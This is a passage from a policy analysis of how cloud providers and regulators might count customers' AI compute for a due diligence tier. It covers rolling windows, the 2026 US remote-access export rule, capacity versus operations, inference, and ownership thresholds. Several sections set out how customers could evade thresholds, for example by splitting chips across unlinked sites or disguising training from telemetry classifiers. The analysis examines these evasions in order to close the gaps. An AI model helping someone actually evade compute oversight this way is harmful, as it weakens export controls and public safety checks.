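With a 30-day window, the compute counted for the run never exceeds a fifth of the threshold. With a three-year window, the run crosses the threshold, but so does a company that keeps 5,000 chips busy with ordinary work and never trains a large model.

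Lowering the threshold in proportion to the window solves one problem but creates another. For 30 days, the threshold would be about 8.2×10^24 operations, which would catch the slow run but also a customer that uses 10^25 operations in one month and none for the rest of the year.

Developers rarely publish how long their runs take, and the best-documented cases are getting old. DeepSeek reported that pretraining its V3 model in 2024 took less than two months on 2,048 chips. Meta used 3.8×10^25 operations to pretrain the largest Llama 3.1 model the same year, on up to 16,384 H100s. At about 400 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly the speed Meta reported, that run would take 67 days of continuous work. A twelve-month window is much longer than either run, but it may not cover every stage of a model's development.

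A developer could still stay out of the tier by stretching a run over two years, which would let it perform 2×10^26 operations without exceeding 10^26 in any twelve months. But the delay would hurt the developer more than the paperwork would. When BIS set chip ceilings for approved data centers under the Diffusion Rule, it treated 12 months as about one generation of training clusters, so a developer that took two years would finish well behind its competitors. I think this makes twelve months a reasonable choice, as long as AI keeps advancing quickly.

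US anti-money-laundering law uses a far shorter window. Treasury rules require banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and banks must add together transactions made within one business day if they know the same person is behind them. Someone who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon triggers a report. Deposits of $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday do not, but federal law makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, even if the money was obtained legally.

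The one-day window catches someone who brings in a large sum over several visits or at several branches. It would be little use for compute, because a daily count would mostly measure how many chips the customer had running. The 60,000-chip run, for example, performs about 1.1×10^24 operations a day.

The ban on splitting carries over better, but it requires proof of intent. A developer can have ordinary reasons for a run that lasts from October to March. A rolling count includes compute from both sides of the new year, whatever the reason for the dates. A ban would be more useful against customers that divide one job among several accounts or providers, which no choice of window prevents.

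### Entering and leaving the tier

On a rolling count, a customer moves up a tier on the day its total passes the threshold, which may be late in the run that the provider wanted to ask about. To get the information earlier, the September 2024 proposal would have required US developers to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months. A notice due on April 15 would have covered plans up to October 15, and the July 15 notice plans up to January 15, so many plans would have appeared twice. The government could still have learned of a run only after it began, if the company planned and started it between two notices.

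The proposed quarterly schedule, which never took effect, was meant to give the government timely information while making the work predictable for companies (Federal Register, 2024). The bureau expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds at the time. The quarter determined only how often companies would report. The threshold applied to a whole run, so all the compute in a run that crossed New Year would have counted toward it.

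A cloud provider could use the six-month outlook without asking customers for much information, because they often reserve large clusters in advance. Suppose a customer has used 4×10^25 operations in the past year and reserves 60,000 H100s for 90 days. If none of the earlier usage drops out of the one-year window before the reservation ends, the customer's total will reach 1.4×10^26, and the provider can start its checks when it takes the reservation.

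A tier also needs a rule for when customers leave it. If status depends only on a calendar-year count, a customer that crosses the threshold on December 20 leaves the tier on January 1, possibly before the provider has finished checking it. A rolling total avoids that, but a customer close to the threshold could move in and out several times a month. A lower exit threshold would prevent this. For example, a customer might enter when its total exceeds 10^26 and leave only after the total has stayed below 8×10^25 for 90 days.

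Under the Federal Register proposal, a company's reporting duties would have taken much longer to end. After reporting a run, a company would have had to confirm for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing further to report. If its last reportable activity fell in the first quarter of 2025, its final confirmation would have been due on January 15, 2027. That may be reasonable when each confirmation is a short email, but it would be harder to justify if staying in the tier meant repeated checks of owners and planned uses.

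A merger can move a customer into a higher tier without any new computing. Suppose a company that steadily uses 6×10^25 operations a year buys one that uses 7×10^25. If the rule combines their past usage, the total becomes 1.3×10^26 on the day the deal closes. If it counts the acquired company's usage only from that day on, the total passes 10^26 about seven months later. Combining the histories better shows what the new group can do, but the provider will need time to check them. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 chip rule allowed a transition of this kind, giving data centers that were already providing the services it restricts 90 days to obtain a license.

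Sales of subsidiaries raise the opposite problem. If a subsidiary's past usage leaves with it, a group can stay under the threshold by selling the subsidiary just before crossing it and buying the subsidiary back later. The rule could keep that usage in the seller's total until it drops out of the window, and also count it for the buyer. This counts the same operations twice, which is easier to accept in a due diligence tier than in a license rule.

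A customer might also close one company and open another to restart its compute count from zero. The 2024 proposal's definition of "company" included a "legal successor", which would probably have prevented this where the new company formally took over the old one's business. The definition might not have covered a new company with the same owners and staff but no legal link to the old one.

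## Counting the capacity a customer holds at one time

The counts described so far add up operations over time. A capacity count instead measures the hardware available to a customer at one moment, whether or not it is in use. Export controls apply to equipment, so they tend to use capacity counts. Since November 19, 2026, the United States has applied one to computing power that foreign data centers rent out.

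### The November 2026 rule

The remote-access rule, section 744.24 of the US export regulations, requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to certain foreign companies. It covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. These companies already needed a license to receive the chips themselves. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to keep them from getting around that requirement by renting computing power. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.

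The license covers the chips, not the rental contract, but an operator can't avoid the requirement by importing chips for other customers and looking for Chinese customers afterwards. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a data center that later starts providing this much computing power needs a license for the change of use. Morrison Foerster adds that the requirement applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export, and that a chip still counts after a foreign manufacturer builds it into its own server. The bureau decides applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, are exempt.

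The same rule requires a license to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. So a Malaysian-owned data center needs a license even if it has no Chinese customers, while an American-owned one in the same country mainly has to monitor the 12,000,000 threshold.

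### One customer or all of them

Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100 chips at the same data center. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so each company's chips have a total TPP of about 4.7 million, and all three companies' chips have about 14.2 million. The data center is well below the threshold if it applies to each customer separately, but above it if it applies to all such customers together.

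The preamble to the rule supports both readings. In one place the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country, and in another to volumes provided to "companies". Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular, and Morrison Foerster uses the plural. The word "aggregate" before TPP could mean adding up either chips or customers. Morrison Foerster lists how the rule adds up capacity among the key issues for companies to raise with the bureau.

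Under the per-customer reading, an operator could rent 700 H100s to each of a hundred unrelated Chinese companies, 70,000 chips in all, without passing the threshold. Under the pooled reading, an operator that already rents 94 eight-chip servers to such companies would pass it by renting out one more, even to a startup. An operator that wants to be safe has to count all these customers' chips together, at least until the bureau explains what it meant.

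A due diligence tier should count each customer's capacity separately, because its purpose is to decide how closely to check that customer. Pooling customers by nationality makes more sense in a license rule, where the government may want to limit how much capacity a whole country can rent.

### Linked data centers

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites connected by a network, which may be a digital link, that lets them operate "as a unified whole", pooling equipment, sharing work and copying each other's data. If a Chinese customer rents 500 H100s at each of two sites, it has 7.9 million TPP at each. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the operator needs a license.

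This description fits an ordinary cloud company rather well. Large cloud companies routinely copy data between regions and move work to wherever there is spare capacity, so their sites could count as linked even if no customer runs one job across two of them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider using separate computing capacity for customers from the listed countries.

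Separating the chips could also defeat the purpose of the threshold. A customer with 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked data centers would have 7,000 chips, enough for about 8.7×10^25 operations a year, but no site would exceed the limit. The customer could still train ten models at once, or train one model at several sites by exchanging its parameters over the internet. It would help if the bureau also clarified whether that exchange would make the sites "linked". The test would be clearer if it depended on what the customer can do with the chips, regardless of how the operator has arranged its network.

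### Existing services and the early reaction

Some data centers were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies when the rule came out. To continue, they must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions", in the preamble's words. An operator has to find out where its customers and their ultimate parents are headquartered, add up the capacity they can use, and either apply for a license or reduce that capacity. A single site that provides 1,000 H100s could presumably get below the threshold by withdrawing 250 of them.

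Under this wording, the operator must have the license by the deadline, so applying by then isn't enough, and the timing depends partly on how quickly the bureau works. The threatened penalty concerns future chip supplies, so it would do little to deter an operator that doesn't plan to buy more. Applying also means telling the government about past service. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau makes "contestable" assertions about whether some earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, so an operator might hesitate to describe its own.

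The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, but companies have already reacted to the rule. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) relays reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks paused loans for related projects. These reports are little help in judging whether 12,000,000 is the right threshold, because the rule's separate license requirement covers all four countries and a lender might be just as nervous if the threshold were twice as high.

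AIAIAI.FYI also reports SemiAnalysis's view that Chinese developers may shift to training models at home and running them abroad. The threshold would make that fairly easy, because inference divides into many small, independent jobs. A company could serve its users from several unlinked sites with 700 chips each. A large training run is much harder to divide.

### Converting capacity into operations

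TPP is a speed multiplied by a bit length, so converting it into operations means dividing by the bit length and multiplying by time:

$$\text{operations}=\frac{K\times10^{12}}{b}\times u\times s$$

Here *K* is the capacity in TPP, *b* the number of bits in each number, *u* the utilization and *s* the time in seconds. If *K* is 12,000,000 and the numbers are 16-bit, the peak speed is 7.5×10^17 operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, a year of continuous use performs 9.5×10^24 operations.

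That is close to the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act, which the same chips would reach in 386 days. They would need almost eleven years to reach 10^26. Reaching 10^26 in one year takes about 8,000 H100s, and reaching it in 90 days takes about 32,500. Heim and colleagues' figure of 60,000 for 90 days is higher because it implies a peak speed more than a third lower and 34 percent utilization.

The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends on the chip model. In its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips below the 21,000 TPP limit. The table uses the makers' published peak speeds for these chips and two newer Nvidia chips.

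| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 | Their 16-bit operations in a year, at 40 percent utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 | 9.5×10^24 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 575 | 9.5×10^24 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 9.5×10^24 |
| Nvidia B300, in a GB300 rack | 60,000 | 201 | 6.3×10^24 |

The B300 differs because a chip's official TPP is the highest it reaches at any bit length. For most chips the bit length makes no difference, since halving the bits doubles the speed. But Nvidia designed the B300 to be especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic, which companies use mostly for inference. At 4 bits it performs 15,000 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 60,000. At 16 bits it performs 2,500 trillion, which would give only 40,000. A customer that trains in 16-bit arithmetic therefore reaches the threshold with a third less useful capacity on B300s than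 on H100s, and three full racks of 72 B300s are enough to reach it.

The threshold is also low by earlier American standards. The small-order exception in the Diffusion Rule allowed each recipient 26,900,000 TPP a year, more than twice the new rule's threshold for a significant volume. Chinese companies couldn't use the exception, however, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. The exception also required exporters to notify the government before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 200 H100s, according to JD Supra.

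With a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, it would hardly matter whether the rule counted the Alder group's four companies together, because each would enter the tier on its own. Elm, the smallest user, ran 2×10^25 operations in the year. At 40 percent utilization, that takes about 1,600 H100s running constantly, or 25 million TPP, and the other three companies used more. With a threshold equal to 8,000 H100s, only Alder Labs would certainly enter, since its run needed about 13,000 chips for 90 days. If Birch spread its work evenly over the year, it would enter only if the rule treated it and Alder Labs as one customer.

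### Peak, average and reserved capacity

A customer's capacity changes from hour to hour, so a rule has to specify which figure to use. It could use the highest capacity in use at any moment, the average over a period, or the capacity the customer has reserved. The average adds the least new information, because multiplying it by time gives the total from the previous section in other units. For example, a twelve-month average of 12,000,000 TPP means about 9.5×10^24 operations.

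Three hypothetical customers, all renting H100s, show how far apart the figures can be. The first uses 3,000 chips for five days and none for the rest of the year. The second reserves 2,000 chips all year but runs only 500. The third is guaranteed 200 chips in a shared cluster of 2,000 and uses the whole cluster for ten hours one night a month, when nobody else needs it.

| Customer | Highest in use | Average over the year | Highest reserved |
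|---|---|---|---|
| Five-day burst | 47.4 million TPP | 0.65 million | 47.4 million |
| Mostly idle reservation | 7.9 million | 7.9 million | 31.6 million |
| Shared cluster | 31.6 million | 3.5 million | 3.2 million |

The burst customer performs about 5×10^23 operations, half a percent of 10^26, yet its highest capacity figure is four times the export threshold. A university with a conference deadline might use compute this way.

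The average gives a sensible figure for the burst but doesn't count the idle reservation. The customer with that reservation could start using 1,500 more chips tomorrow without asking anyone, or let another company use them. Reserved capacity also appears in the provider's records before any computing begins, so the checks can start early. Counting reservations works less well for shared clusters, where customers often use far more than they have reserved.

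The export rule probably comes closest to counting reservations, although it doesn't use the word. Its preamble refers to providing "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and a customer has access to a chip it has reserved whether or not the chip is busy. On that reading, the idle reservation counts in full. The shared cluster is harder to classify because the customer has access to all 2,000 chips for ten hours a month, and the published accounts of the rule give no minimum duration. On a literal reading, a single night of access could be enough to count all 2,000.

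A drafter could combine the measures for a due diligence tier. Each hour, the provider would record the larger of the capacity reserved and the capacity in use, and the rule would compare the highest 30-day average with the threshold. The burst customer would then average 7.9 million TPP, the shared-cluster customer about 3.6 million and the customer with the idle reservation 31.6 million. With a threshold of 12 million, only the customer with the idle reservation enters the tier. Averaging causes little delay for the customers that matter most, since 60,000 H100s would push the average over the threshold in less than ten hours.

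A customer that keeps 750 chips busy for years would never enter the tier by this measure, however many operations it accumulated. The twelve-month total is meant to cover long, slow runs of that kind.

A capacity count can assign rented chips to either their owner or the customer renting them. Under the Diffusion Rule, certain approved cloud companies could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside a group of close allies. According to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, the total covered chips "owned by the entity and all its subsidiary and parent entities". Counting by ownership suited a limit on where cloud companies build, but it would be useless in a customer tier, because a developer that rents 60,000 chips and owns none would have a capacity of zero.

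### Whether location should matter

The cluster test in Executive Order 14110 was also a capacity threshold. In 16-bit arithmetic, its 10^20 operations per second equal 1.6 billion TPP, or about 101,000 H100s. That is 133 times the 2026 export threshold. The order was meant to identify the few sites that could train a frontier model in about a month, and it required only a report.

The order counted machines together only if they were in the same data center, no matter how fast the links between data centers were. The September 2024 proposal for AI developers dropped that condition and relied on the speed of the links between machines, raising the threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

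Companies can now buy a ready-made fast connection between data centers. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centers 83 kilometers apart with 12 strands of optical fiber and presents them to customers as one cluster. Light takes about 0.4 milliseconds to travel that distance in fiber, which is negligible when one step of a large training run can take several seconds. The launch doesn't prove that two sites train a model as efficiently as one would, but Google reported in 2023 that it had trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centers.

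The amount of data is the harder constraint. When two sites train one model together, each typically keeps its own copy, works on different examples and then sends its changes to the other. For a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each, the changes come to 16 trillion bits, which take 160 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits per second. If a training step takes ten seconds, the chips spend most of their time waiting when the sites exchange changes after every step, but only about 3 percent of it when they exchange after every 500 steps.

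Google DeepMind tested such a schedule in 2023 under the name DiLoCo. Eight groups of chips that exchanged their changes every 500 steps trained models of up to 400 million parameters about as well as groups that exchanged them constantly. In 2024 Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on three continents, which took roughly 6×10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. So the evidence for training over slow links comes from models far smaller than those a tier is meant to cover, while at least one frontier model has been trained over fast links between nearby sites.

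A rule that counts only the capacity within a single building has little merit. Counting sites together when the link between them meets a minimum speed is better, but it would miss sites that exchange data rarely, and someone would have to inspect the network. To set a customer's tier, a provider can avoid both problems by adding up the capacity the customer holds across all the provider's sites, as it already does for billing.

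Counting a customer's capacity across all sites puts some harmless customers in the tier. A video service that keeps one eight-chip H100 server in each of 100 cities, to be near its viewers, holds 12.6 million TPP and would pass a threshold of 12,000,000, although it would struggle to train a large model on machines so scattered. This seems acceptable if the customer only has to answer a few extra questions, but a test for linked sites would be easier to defend if the result were a refused license.

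Location also matters legally. The November rule deals with overseas data centers, but Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. A due diligence tier for American cloud providers would at least cover Chinese companies that rent data center capacity there, though not those that own the building and the chips.

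## Whether inference and non-AI work should count

A provider charges the same hourly price whether a chip trains a model, answers customers' questions or simulates the weather. A capacity count is also the same for all three uses. A count of operations can include all work or exclude some kinds, and in the Alder case that choice can determine whether the group enters the tier.

### Six kinds of work

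| Work | Main risk | What a provider can probably see |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A new model with dangerous abilities | Thousands of linked chips working in step for weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | New skills, such as hacking, added to an existing model | A mixture of inference and training |
| Synthetic data generation | One model's abilities passed on to another | Inference |
| Internal use of models for research | Faster development of the next model, out of public view | Inference |
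| Serving outside users | Misuse by users, or by large teams of AI agents | Inference, with traffic from many outside addresses |
| Non-AI work, such as weather simulation or rendering | Little that concerns an AI rule | Different number formats and patterns of power use |

A large AI developer may do the first five on the same rented chips. Reinforcement learning is the hardest to classify, because the model has to attempt each task many times before the developer can reward its successes. Generating those attempts is inference, which often uses most of the stage's compute. A rule that exempted "inference" without defining it could exempt most of the compute in a stage that California's SB 53 explicitly counts.

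An hour of chip time also yields a different number of operations in inference than in training. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis by Denain and Wu (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, assumes that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. Its appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1 to 10 percent. If a provider assumes the 34 percent from the H100 example and the chips run at 10 percent, it will calculate 3.4 times the customer's actual total. The error can be larger for weather simulations that use 64-bit numbers, because an H100's peak speed at 64 bits is about a fifteenth of its peak speed at 16 bits.

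### Training alone, or everything

One reason to count only training is that a model's abilities come from training. Serving a chatbot to ten times as many people takes about ten times the compute but doesn't make the model more capable. The developer can also copy the model to another provider once training is finished, so the first provider's best chance to ask questions is during the training run.

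Dangerous inference can also be far too small to reach a compute threshold. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter to write one token, which is a word or part of a word. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, would use about 3×10^20 operations in a year if it had 100 billion parameters and wrote 50 tokens a second. Ten thousand of them could do a lot of hacking and would use about 3 percent of 10^26 operations. Reading documents and code increases that, perhaps several-fold, but the total would probably still fall short.

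The philosopher Toby Ord has made the main argument on the other side. His *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) considers what happens as developers put more of their growing compute into running models and less into pretraining them. They might let a finished model reason for longer about each question. A model trained with 8×10^25 operations might then do as well as one trained with 2×10^26 that answers at once, and a count of training compute would not reveal it. The first version of his argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), warned that this could derail rules based on training compute.

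Ord expects longer reasoning to make open-weight models, which anyone can download, somewhat less important, because they are less useful to someone without the chips to run them well. But a customer can download a model and rent those chips without doing any training. A provider that counts only training compute would have no reason to look at this customer, even though the chips it rents out are all the customer lacks.

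Ord also suggests that developers could use the extra inference inside the lab to train better models. A developer can let a model reason at length, train it to reach the same answers quickly, and then repeat the process with the improved model. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, improved this way. Each round may be mostly inference, but it produces a more capable model, so leaving that inference out of a training count makes little sense.

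Companies also run agents in large teams. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity for running agents was growing 4.6 times a year, while total computing capacity was growing 2.6 times. The same amount of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A fixed threshold for inference would go out of date, as a fixed threshold for training does.

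Some of those agents do AI research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an earlier projection of how a leading AI company would use its compute in 2027, assigned only 5 to 10 percent to running the AI researchers, 35 percent to their experiments, and 20 percent to synthetic data. If those shares are roughly right, a count that includes all training, not only the final run, would cover many of the experiments but little of the compute used to run the agents.

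*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation, and finds no comprehensive framework yet for governing inference. The arguments for counting inference are more convincing when it contributes to new models than when it serves the public. A rule could exempt inference that serves the public and count inference that contributes to new models, but only if someone can distinguish the two.

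### How AI companies divide their compute

Published estimates usually divide compute into research and development (R&D) and serving customers. This differs from dividing it into training and inference, because R&D includes generating synthetic data, reinforcement learning and the company's own use of its models, all of which involve inference.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 compute split between R&D and serving customers at roughly half and half, based on reported figures, with a higher share for R&D the year before. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, uses the company's stock market filing to report that most of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers.

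The final training runs that produce released models account for only a small part of R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu estimate that part at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, and at 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, both Chinese developers. For the Chinese companies, they took a year's spending from stock market documents and compared it with the models released in a year that began one quarter later. They converted each model's estimated operations into dollars, assuming a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with varying assumptions.

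The ranges are wide. For example, MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent range of 6.4 to 23.5. The percentages also measure spending rather than operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the final runs' share of operations is probably higher.

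For a company of Z.ai's size, the choice of which workloads to count could decide the tier. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in twelve months. At $2.25 per chip-hour and 25 percent utilization, that pays for about 8.5×10^25 operations on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The final training runs would account for only about 10^25 of those. Z.ai would therefore be far below the 10^26 threshold if only final runs counted, but might exceed it if all its computing counted, including its service to customers. Other prices and speeds from Denain and Wu's ranges give an R&D total anywhere from 4×10^25 to 1.8×10^26.

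OpenAI is so large that counting or excluding inference and non-AI work makes no difference. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing capacity equal to 1.74 million H100s, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate is based on the electrical power OpenAI disclosed and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also calculates a figure of 1.64 million from cloud spending. Both figures describe available chips and ignore idle time. But about 8,000 H100s can reach 10^26 operations in a year, so a twentieth of OpenAI's capacity could pass the threshold ten times over.

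Counting inference also raises the question of whose total it belongs to, because cloud companies run developers' models for their own customers. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that more than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, while OpenAI, at least before 2026, did not pay for the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models. A rule that assigned compute to whoever paid for it would therefore have counted this inference toward Anthropic's total but not OpenAI's. Epoch AI follows the companies' own accounting and says this choice could change its estimates by around 10 to 25 percent.

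### Telling workloads apart

Researchers have been trying to recognize workloads without looking at the customer's code. Tang and Chen (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, introduced a labeled set of data center records for testing such methods. Heim and colleagues cite a 2022 classifier that distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy, but they doubt that such results carry over to frontier AI in commercial data centers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed workload classification that protects privacy and resists cheating as an unsolved problem.

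Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested a method that a cloud provider could use to tell training from other work. Once a second, they read nine standard measurements from Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific computing, rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier labeled 30-second stretches as training or not training, and was right 98.2 percent of the time. It missed 1.1 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the rest.

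That false-alarm rate would be a nuisance for a provider with few customers who train models. If 5 of its 1,000 customers are training and it checks each customer once, it will probably flag all 5, along with about 30 others. To reduce false alarms, it could monitor each customer for hours instead of half a minute, or it could require stronger evidence before flagging anyone, though it would then miss more training.

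Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool their own classifier. Over five rounds they invented 20 kinds of disguise, such as mixing training with inference, and retrained the classifier after each round. The disguises hardest to detect came from an attacker who could study an earlier version of the classifier. When a disguise of this type was left out of the retraining, the classifier detected the disguised training only 43 to 87 percent of the time. But it detected disguised training spread over several chips at least 99.6 percent of the time. This is encouraging for a tier aimed at very large runs, although the largest test used only eight chips.

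The method works only if the readings are genuine. A provider that controls the host computer can collect them itself. But large customers often rent whole servers and install their own software, which might let them falsify the readings.

An outside power meter avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of the chip running 17 open models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. It recognized training largely by the chip's updates to the model's parameters, and the researchers ensured that every training recording included at least one complete update. A five-second sample from a very large training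 run might not include one, because a single step can take longer than that.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose measuring the power supply of an entire facility. When many chips train a model together, they alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, which makes the facility's power use rise and fall. On simulated data, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise the researchers found hid 13 percent of runs for a full day, but in a small experiment, training a model equally well with that disguise took 93 percent more compute.

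A facility meter would be less useful to a cloud provider than to an outside inspector. It detects a rhythm that large batches of inference can also produce, and it can't measure how big a run is. In a building with several tenants, it also wouldn't show which one was training.

Number format helps somewhat in telling AI work from non-AI work, since low-precision numbers may be more common in AI. But it is a poor way to separate training from inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that developers have already trained large models with 8-bit numbers.

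None of this work tries to distinguish between uses of inference. A chip does much the same calculations whether it is generating synthetic data, serving customers or running a company's research agents. Traffic from many outside addresses suggests a public service, but a company's own staff and agents can also connect over the internet. A provider is therefore much better able to test a customer's claim that it isn't training a model than a claim that its inference is for the public.

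### Ordinary businesses in the top tier

Counting all compute could fill the top tier with companies that have no interest in frontier AI. Frontier labs use less than half of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. Even at Meta, which does develop frontier AI, Epoch AI's estimates imply that about half of the working AI chips at the end of 2025, equal to roughly 800,000 H100s, served the core business, such as recommender systems for posts and advertisements. Meta owns most of its chips, so a rule for cloud providers would not cover most of them. But a retailer that rented about 8,000 H100s for similar work and kept them busy all year could reach 10^26 operations.

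The supply of chips limits how many customers can reach the tier. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold chips equal to just over 13 million H100s by the end of 2025. If customers had rented all of them in equal shares, about 1,600 customers could have reached 10^26 in a year. Including chips from Google, Amazon and others would raise that number, but the concentration of compute in a few companies lowers it much more. Five AI developers had capacity equal to about 6 million H100s. So the objection isn't very serious at 10^26. It is more serious at 10^25, the threshold Anthropic now recommends for developers, because 800 H100s would be enough to reach it and many ordinary companies could have that capacity.

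One reply is to count only accelerators, chips designed to do many calculations at once. Providers would then not have to count websites and databases, which run mostly on ordinary processors, but this would hardly change which customers are in the tier. An ordinary server processor performs perhaps 5 trillion operations per second at its peak, so a customer would need more than 600,000 of them running at full speed all year to reach 10^26 operations. The retailer's recommendation system runs on accelerators and would still count.

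Separate totals would help the retailer more. A rule might set a threshold of 10^26 operations for training and 10^27 for inference, with reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation counted as training. A retailer with 2×10^26 operations of inference would then stay out of the tier. A customer with 9×10^25 operations of training and 9×10^26 of inference would also stay out, which may be too generous. The provider would also have to divide every large customer's usage correctly between training and inference, and it can't tell from the outside which inference is producing synthetic data.

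A third approach counts everything but lets customers seek an exemption. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they intend to do with the hardware, and investigating when the classification is uncertain. Treasury rules similarly let US banks exempt listed companies and some other established businesses from reports on large cash transactions. A cloud customer could declare that it uses its chips only to serve users, and the provider could check them from time to time for signs of training. A customer that lied about generating synthetic data would probably go undetected for longer than one that lied about pretraining.

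This third approach fits a due diligence tier best. The tier is meant partly to find out what heavy users are doing, and if only training counted, the provider would have to know that before it had any reason to ask. A retailer that enters the tier by mistake spends an afternoon on paperwork, so it has less need for an outright exemption like the one for recommender systems in the November 2026 chip rule.

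### The Alder group without Birch's inference

If a rule counts every company that Alder Holdings owns at least half of, Alder Labs, Birch and Cedar have a total of 1.1×10^26 operations, which puts the group in the tier. If the rule leaves out Birch's 2×10^25 operations of inference, the total drops to 9×10^25 and the group falls below the tier.

The result could reverse again depending on why Birch runs the models. An exemption for public services would apply if the models answer shoppers' questions, but if they write training data for Alder Labs, a rule that counts synthetic data would bring the total back to 1.1×10^26. Provider P might not be able to distinguish these uses by how the chips behave, so it would have to ask Birch and check the answer against network traffic or other records.

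An error in converting chip-hours to operations could also wrongly put the group in the tier or keep it out. Suppose P calculated Birch's 2×10^25 by assuming 34 percent utilization, but the chips ran at 10 percent. Birch's inference then took only about 6×10^24 operations, and the group's true total is 9.6×10^25, which is below the threshold even with all the inference included.

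## Ownership percentages that make firms one customer

The Alder group's total of 1.1×10^26 operations includes those run by Cedar, of which Alder Holdings owns exactly half. If the rule counted only companies more than half owned by the parent, the total would be 7×10^25, well below the tier. Compute rules offer little guidance on which ownership threshold to use. Laws on sanctions, export control, banking, commodity trading and mergers offer more, with thresholds from 10 percent to just over 50 percent.

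### The Treasury's 50 percent rule

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American sanctions, publishes a list of blocked persons. These are people and companies whose property Americans must freeze and with whom they generally may not deal. To keep blocked persons from avoiding these restrictions through unlisted companies, OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) also applies them to any company in which blocked persons own 50 percent or more, "whether individually or in the aggregate, directly or indirectly".

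OFAC's FAQs include the five cases below. X is a blocked person, and A, B and C are companies that aren't on OFAC's list. The second column shows what share X would own if the percentages in each chain were multiplied together, a method OFAC doesn't use.

| Holdings | X's multiplied share of the last company | Share OFAC counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
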